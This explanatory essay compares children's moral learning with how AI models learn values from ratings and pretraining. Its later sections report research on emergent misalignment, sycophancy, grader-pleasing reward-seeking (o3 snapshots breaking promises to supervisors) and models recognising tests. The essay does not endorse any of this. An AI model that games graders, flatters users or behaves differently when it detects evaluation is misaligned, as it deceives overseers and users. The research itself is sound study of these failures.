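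- Another would also have simple reactions to sights and sounds, such as a reward for seeing a smile and a penalty for hearing someone cry.
- A third would have a circuit like the one Byrnes proposes, with rewards that depend on how others seem to feel.

Agents placed in the same community would still have different experiences, because an agent that likes smiles will spend more time with others and so learn more about them. To keep experience fixed, researchers could record everything one agent sees and does, then train the others on the recording, calculating each agent's rewards separately. They should also let each group explore freely, because an innate drive could help a child learn about people by making the child seek them out.

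After training, the researchers would test whether the agents help when nobody can repay or punish them. They should let the agents continue learning during this test, since even a selfish agent may help for a while out of habit. They should also include victims whom the agent cannot see or hear, because an agent penalized for hearing crying can avoid the penalty either by helping or by walking away.

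| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Agents with rewards only for food and safety keep helping when they gain nothing by it. | Concern for others does not require social drives. |
| They help only when others can repay or punish them. | They have learned what others enforce, but not to care. |
| Agents that react to smiles and crying also help victims they cannot see or hear. | Simple rewards can grow into a wider concern, as shard theory predicts. |
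| Only agents with Byrnes's circuit do so. | This kind of learner needs a more specialized social drive. |

As in the ablation experiments, success would be more informative than failure, because an agent could fail due to a poor learning method or a simulated community that was much too simple. Even if an agent needed a social drive, that would not show that people need innate *moral* knowledge.

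### The designer's choices

One objection to all these simulations is that the designer's choices largely determine the outcome. An agent that gets a bonus for going to crying babies learns to go to them, but we learn little from this about where human kindness comes from. In the ultimatum example, raising β from 0.4 to 0.6 makes a stingy agent fair, and the simulation does not show which value is closer to a human child's. The design of the simulated world also matters. Köster and colleagues made food so plentiful that agents had no reason to compete for it, and made offenders change color so that the other agents did not have to work out who was guilty.

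Designers can leave some of these choices to the simulation, though someone still has to decide what counts as doing well. *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* (2023) used simulated evolution to find norms that would help agents learn to share out the work, running it 30 times in each of several environments. The runs produced similar norms only when the researchers built in a preference for simple ones. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) explains how norms can emerge through correlated equilibria, in which everyone does best by following a shared signal as long as the others do too, as drivers do with traffic lights.

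The objection is weaker when agents learn something that the designer did not directly reward. Köster and colleagues rewarded agents for punishing offenders, but they did not build in the result that a pointless taboo would help the agents avoid poison. Such a finding is more convincing if it also appears with other rewards and in other simulated worlds. Researchers who want to test nativism should therefore vary the size of each built-in reward and report how far they can change it before the agents stop caring about one another.

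Experiments with reward-learning agents would show which drives are sufficient for that kind of learner, but not which drives people have. To find the human drives, Byrnes suggests looking for the innate face detector in the brainstem, tracing which cells it connects to, and studying those cells one by one.

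## Learning values from limited human feedback

The designer of a simulated world can decide that a berry is worth four points. Nobody knows how to write a formula for honesty or kindness, so AI companies collect people's judgments of particular answers and train models on them. Any such collection fits many sets of values. Suppose raters prefer answers that admit uncertainty over answers that bluff. A model could earn good ratings by being honest, by sounding modest, or by giving whatever answer the rater will like. These strategies differ only in unusual cases, such as when the rater holds a false belief, and the ratings may include few such cases.

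AI developers therefore face a version of the poverty of the stimulus problem. Nativists and empiricists disagree about what fills the gap between the evidence children receive and what they come to know, but developers can choose much of what fills the corresponding gap in a model.

### From ratings to a reward

In learning from human feedback, the second model, which predicts people's choices between answers, is called the reward model. It gives each answer a score, r, and turns the scores into a probability:

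P(people choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that people prefer A is 50%. If people choose A three times out of four, its score ends up about 1.1 higher than B's, because ln 3 ≈ 1.1. When developers train the language model to score well, they usually penalize it for moving far from its starting point, because the scores become unreliable for answers unlike any that people have rated. For mathematics and code, a program that checks the result often replaces the reward model. A "grader" is anything that scores answers during training.

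The formula treats people as noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose the better answer but make random mistakes, mostly when two answers are close in quality. Real mistakes, however, often lean in the same direction. If 60% of raters prefer a long wrong answer to a short correct one, the wrong answer gets the higher score, and collecting more ratings only makes that result more certain.

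### Behavior does not fix preferences

Even unlimited evidence about what people do would not settle what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagined an observer who knows exactly how a person would act in every situation. To infer the person's values, the observer has to split this behavior into a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which describes how the person turns wants into actions, mistakes included. A split fits if

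p(R) = π

where π, the policy, is the person's complete behavior. A student who sets an alarm for six and turns it off every morning may want to get up and fail, or want to stay in bed and succeed. The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes the two fit. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

People would normally look for the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and find that some absurd splits are about as simple as any split can be:

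| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the student |
|---|---|---|
| Produces π whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts out of pure habit. |
| Takes the act with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | All she ever wants is to do exactly what she does. |
| Takes the act with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | She always does what she likes least. |

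Every sensible split of behavior π into a planner p and a reward R also has an opposite. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward as p would respond to the negative of that reward. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so a person with the opposite values and the opposite way of planning would behave identically. The opposite split takes only slightly more code to describe.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible split is much more complex than the absurd ones because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. But this part of the case is a conjecture, and critics object that the same argument would apply to physics. Physicists split the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions, and they find sensible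 laws even though an absurd split is always available, in which the starting conditions list everything that ever happens and the laws do nothing. The sensible account of a person may likewise be the shortest way to generate their behavior, and nobody has shown that it isn't. But even if the sensible split were the simplest, its exact opposite would be almost as simple. This problem is harder to dismiss, because the difference is too small to rely on for anything important.

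Yet people constantly work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must rely on "shared priors, beyond simplicity, that are not learned from observations". This is the strongest form of a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, since no amount of observed behavior would be enough. But it does little to support moral nativism, because assumptions about wanting and reasoning, like the notions of means and side effects, are not specifically moral. A child could also start from its own experience of wanting a toy and failing to get it, and assume that other people are similar.

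A language model can get the assumptions from people. Novels, diaries and gossip are full of explanations of what somebody really wanted and where they went wrong, and a model learns to predict such explanations during pretraining. It only has to predict that most people would think the student wants to get up, without proving that the student does. Developers who treat those opinions as correct are still making an assumption.

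### How much can ratings teach?

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A perfectly reliable comparison between two answers therefore carries at most one bit. If the rater is right with probability q, it carries at most

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

For q = 0.75, this is 1 − 0.311 − 0.5 ≈ 0.19 bits, so 10,000 such comparisons carry under 1,900 bits. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so the whole collection contains about as much information as a page of text.

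Even this amount is an upper limit, because a comparison provides less information when the model could already predict its result. Many comparisons mainly show that people like clear formatting. Ratings from another AI model increase the number of comparisons but add no new information from people.

Whether 1,900 bits is a lot depends on how many possibilities the learner has to choose among. Picking one of the 59,049 possible rules about an act with ten yes-or-no features takes only about 16 bits, so 84 of these unreliable comparisons could in principle be enough. A network with billions of adjustable numbers can represent vastly more sets of values. If it behaves sensibly on new questions after a modest number of ratings, most of the information it needed must have come from its prior, which in a language model comes mostly from pretraining. The reward model usually starts as a copy of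 a pretrained model too. When raters mark down insults in English and the reward model then gives low scores to insults in Finnish, it learned that the two are alike from pretraining, not from the ratings.

### A thousand examples

In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA, a version of a 65-billion-parameter model, on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without any ratings. People judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The team proposed that models need little post-training because they learn almost all their knowledge in pretraining, and alignment mainly teaches them which style to use with users. Later experiments have tested whether moral judgments, too, are mostly in place before post-training.

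The most direct test is the one by Alizadeh and colleagues. They used a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, which gets moral judgments out of a base model without any human labels:

1. Label a few statements "true" or "false" at random. One example is that it is polite to quit a job with no notice.
2. Propose a label for another statement, or a new label for an old one.
3. Score the whole set by how well the model can predict each label from all the others, and subtract points for contradictions.
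4. Keep changes that raise the score, and occasionally one that lowers it, so that the search does not get stuck.

On a sample of 2,024 everyday moral judgments, the resulting labels matched people's at least 81% of the time in all four models. On the commonsense part of ETHICS, the method improved on asking the base model, raising accuracy from 65% to 86% in the smallest Llama model and from 67% to 96% in a Mistral model. Training the models on these labels worked about as well as training them on human ones. The method did much worse on questions about which of two experiences is more pleasant, where the same two models reached 60%.

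These results suggest that ratings often select values that a model already represents. But the models could have learned some of the answers directly, because both collections were public before developers trained the models. ETHICS also excludes scenarios on which its raters disagreed. The method therefore recovered mostly uncontroversial judgments, but developers most need help with disputed cases like the loop.

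Coherence also doesn't guarantee good values. Reversing every label would leave the set just as free of contradictions, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror image. The model avoids this because pretraining taught it what people call true and polite, but a model with bad but consistent values could produce bad but consistent labels. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), some methods of this general kind reduced misaligned behavior, while one increased it under some settings.

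### Do more moral examples help?

If a model's moral judgments depend mostly on pretraining, training it on more examples afterwards might improve them little. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) increased the number of training examples from 1,000 to about 210,000. A model learning to tell positive from negative reviews kept improving and came close to perfect accuracy. When the same kind of model learned to sort situations by moral area, its accuracy on new situations did not improve on one of two datasets and barely improved on the other.

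Liu and colleagues explain that morally similar situations need not resemble each other. Their dataset labels both "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and hiding marijuana use from one's mother as disrespect for authority. A model that generalizes by similarity of wording would miss the connection, but so would many people. Debatable labels would also lead a model to memorize its training examples and then make mistakes on new ones, as this one did. The model tested was BERT, from 2018, so the result is weak evidence about what current models can learn.

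A much larger study shows that post-training can matter in ways that are not visible in average scores. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) examined 741 snapshots from the training of 30 open models. They gave each snapshot a short moral story and a verdict they had written as if it were the model's own. The user then either disagreed without giving a new reason or made a neutral remark. In one story, someone put peanuts in a friend's cookies *because* the friend had a deadly nut allergy. When the user disagreed with the verdict on this story, the probability that the model Hermes-3 would abandon that verdict rose from 12% to 94%.

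Most of the models already gave in to users before post-training, which raised or lowered the average amount by a median of only 11 percentage points. But post-training did change which stories a model gave in on. The researchers tried to predict these stories after accounting for how the models answered without pressure. When the user stated an opposing opinion, using the previous stage of the model's own post-training removed 85 to 98% of the remaining error. Using a different model with the same pretraining removed at most 44%, and using the base model removed at most 15%.

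So pretraining can give a model a general tendency, while post-training determines where that tendency appears. This limits what we can conclude from LIMA, because a developer cannot assume that two models with the same pretraining will fail on the same moral questions.

### When narrow training spreads

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues published a simple example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had fit the training levels equally well, just as two rules for forming questions fit a child's short sentences. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brown and Young studied over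 100 training sequences, tested the agents in more than 250 new environments, and found that salient features drive how goals generalize. An agent can therefore strongly prefer one of two goals even if its training rewarded both equally.

Language models can generalize far beyond their training examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. In some answers, it recommended that AI enslave humanity. Broad misbehavior that results from narrow training like this is called emergent misalignment.

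The size principle would have predicted that the model would learn "write insecure code" rather than "harm people", because the first rule is much narrower and all 6,000 examples fit it. The model learned the broad rule instead, so its prior must have favored that rule enough to outweigh the examples. One plausible reason is that in ordinary text, a person who secretly sabotages a customer's software tends to be malicious in other ways too.

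The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for the code to use in teaching a class about security. This model did not become hostile. The two sets of examples differed almost only in the code's apparent purpose. What a model learns from an example therefore evidently depends on why someone seems to have acted as they did. The distinction between means and side effects also depends on a person's reasons for acting.

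Training a model on examples of good behavior can also improve its behavior more broadly, but developers cannot yet count on it. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes an experiment in which OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and fairness. OpenAI ran more than 50 other tests, and the model did better on over 80% of them than a model given the same amount of ordinary training. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker effects on others. They suspect that their training data were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

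### Which traits spread in training?

A common form of reinforcement learning has the model write several answers to the same prompt, then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. It strengthens everything about those answers, including features that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the effect follows an equation from evolutionary biology. For traits that can be read off the answers themselves, it is

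ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, T is the average of s over all the model's answers, and ω is an answer's new probability divided by its old one. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to become more likely. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user. If a training step multiplies the probability of flattering answers by 1.1 and of the others by 0.9, the share of flattering answers rises by 0.05, from 50% to 55%. The increase is the same whether flattery caused the high scores or merely accompanied them.

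In a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, a trait that never affected the reward spread when it tended to accompany good answers and declined when it tended to accompany bad ones. A trait that no answer showed could not spread. Soubki and colleagues also trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a user's hint. They rewarded only correct answers and varied how often the hint was right. The equation closely tracked how much wrong hints swayed the model during training. If users are right 90% of the time, answers that agree with them are usually correct, so a model can learn to agree even though nobody rewarded agreement.

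The equation also shows why the starting point matters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the push that a behavior receives from one batch of training as

push = learning constant × share of answers that show the behavior × their average advantage in reward

If two behaviors earn the same advantage, one that appears in half the answers thus gets 50 times the push of one that appears in 1% of them. The developers predicted changes in alignment-related behavior more accurately from these two quantities than from how common the behavior was beforehand. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes the pattern as "rich-get-richer". Pretraining therefore affects how a model interprets its rewards and also determines which behaviors are common enough for the rewards to strengthen.

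### Pleasing the grader

It is especially hard to rule out that a model has learned to do whatever raters reward, rather than the intended values, because that rule fits every rating by definition. If raters always reward honesty, an honest model and a model that aims for high scores will behave identically. If raters make predictable mistakes, the ratings favor the wrong rule. Suppose raters prefer a confident wrong answer in one comparison out of twenty. A model that aims at the truth loses reward in those cases, while a model that aims to please the raters does not.

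Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They wrote two sets of invented documents. In one, the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are the other way round. They trained one copy of a model on each set, then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without any safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise:

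| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot followed the grader's preference in both cases, and its written reasoning often made this choice explicit. The researchers saw a similar upward trend on average across 14 coding tests when the documents concerned harmless matters such as which quotation marks to use. In a separate open model, training that rewarded cheating on tests increased the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

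The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) found no effect when trying to repeat it on Olmo 3, whose developers published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training, or the tendency may depend on details of how OpenAI trained o3.

The usual remedy for goal misgeneralization is more varied training. Moving the coin around during training would teach an agent to pursue the coin instead of heading in a fixed direction. But varied training would not correct a model that accurately predicts what the grader wants in each new situation, and it could make the problem worse. Suppose a developer divides 10,000 training steps equally among 100 kinds of task. A habit that works on only one kind of task can be reinforced in only 100 steps, whereas the strategy of predicting what the grader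 wants can be reinforced in all 10,000.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, turns this reasoning into a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. The toy model in *Physics of RL* supports this hypothesis. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be before it takes over. Honesty could in principle also be such a strategy, but only if graders reward it everywhere.

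### What could fill the gap?

Developers can also choose questions that better distinguish between possible sets of values. If two sets of values agree on 99 questions out of 100, only about 100 of 10,000 random comparisons can tell them apart. If raters are right 75% of the time, each answer to one of those questions changes the odds by a factor of three (0.75/0.25). Ten such questions, with eight answers favoring one set and two favoring the other, give odds of 3⁸/3², or 729 to 1. To find such questions, developers could train several reward models on the same ratings and look for prompts on which their scores disagree. This method would miss a set of values that none of the reward models had learned.

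Questions that separate two sets of values will often also divide people. When people are divided, each answer provides very little information about the majority view. In the loop case, where people split 55 to 45, each answer carries about 0.007 bits, less than a twentieth of what it carries when 75% agree. Developers would have to ask many more people. They would also have to decide whether the model should learn the majority's verdict or learn that people disagree, a choice that no number of ratings can settle.

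A rating shows which answer someone preferred, but a stated reason also rules out many explanations for that preference at once. A parent who tells a girl "You can't use your brother like that" does more than another scolding would to show her that the problem was treating him as a means, not the rough contact. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models that replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some especially dangerous cases. Under the constitution, Claude should generally put human oversight first when aims conflict, because current models may have mistaken views or flawed values. Anthropic thus tells Claude that training may have taught it the wrong thing, which is the developer's version of the poverty of the stimulus problem.

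A constitution can provide evidence about values in cases that nobody has rated, but unlike ratings, it records what its writers think they value. Most people in the trolley experiments could not state the principle behind their own judgments, so a constitution may leave out principles its writers follow or include ones they don't. It also relies on words such as "honest" and "harm", whose meanings a model learns mainly from pretraining.

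In the experiment on insecure code, a stated purpose changed what the model learned from identical code, which is some evidence that explanations work. Højmark and colleagues mention a related technique, inoculation prompting, in which developers word the training prompts to request the behavior they reward. It reduces harmful generalization but does not eliminate it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* suggests that training may strengthen the motive behind a successful answer along with the answer, so reasons might matter even when the outputs are the same. A model that solved a problem by thinking about the user's needs could then turn out differently from one that solved it by thinking about the grader. A fair test would train copies of one model on the same cases, with and without the reasons, and compare them on cases that the reasons cover but the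 examples do not.

Better pretraining text changes the prior, as the earlier experiment with stories about well-behaved AI suggests. If the equations for how traits spread are right, such text helps in two ways, by making good behavior easier to infer from a few ratings and more common when reinforcement learning begins. However, if graders reward cheating over a long enough training run, the model's initial good habits will become less common.

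Well-chosen questions and varied examples help when two sets of values lead to different behavior that graders can recognize. Reasons and pretraining text can help even when the behavior would be the same, which makes them the more promising defense against a model that has learned to please its grader. They are also harder to check, because their effect may not show in the model's behavior.

### How far does the comparison with children go?

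Unlike an infant, a pretrained model has already learned from a large amount of adult moral argument. It is more like an adult starting a job in an unfamiliar office, who needs only a few hints to work out the local rules. If a model needs few human ratings, this shows that its prior is good, but that prior came from other people's words, so the result is not evidence that children are born with anything similar.

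Developers have one advantage over psychologists in that they can examine the prior directly, by testing the base model, and can change it. Nobody can test a child before it has had any experience, because even a newborn has had some.

The comparison fails most seriously on motivation, which has no real counterpart in grammar. The late o3 snapshot could evidently tell keeping a promise from breaking it, since it usually kept the promise when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. More moral knowledge would not have changed what it did. Children, too, sometimes behave well only when observed, but they may have innate drives that make another person's distress matter to them even when nobody is watching. A language model has no such drives unless training happens to produce something with the same effect.

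This also makes values harder to test than grammar, because a model that seeks approval has a reason to give the approved answer whenever it recognizes a moral test. It has no such reason to hide what it knows about auxiliary verbs. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Partly for this reason, Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt and instead trained opposite beliefs about them into two copies of the model, which could not be done with a child. Some models still recognized the setup as a test, and one reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.
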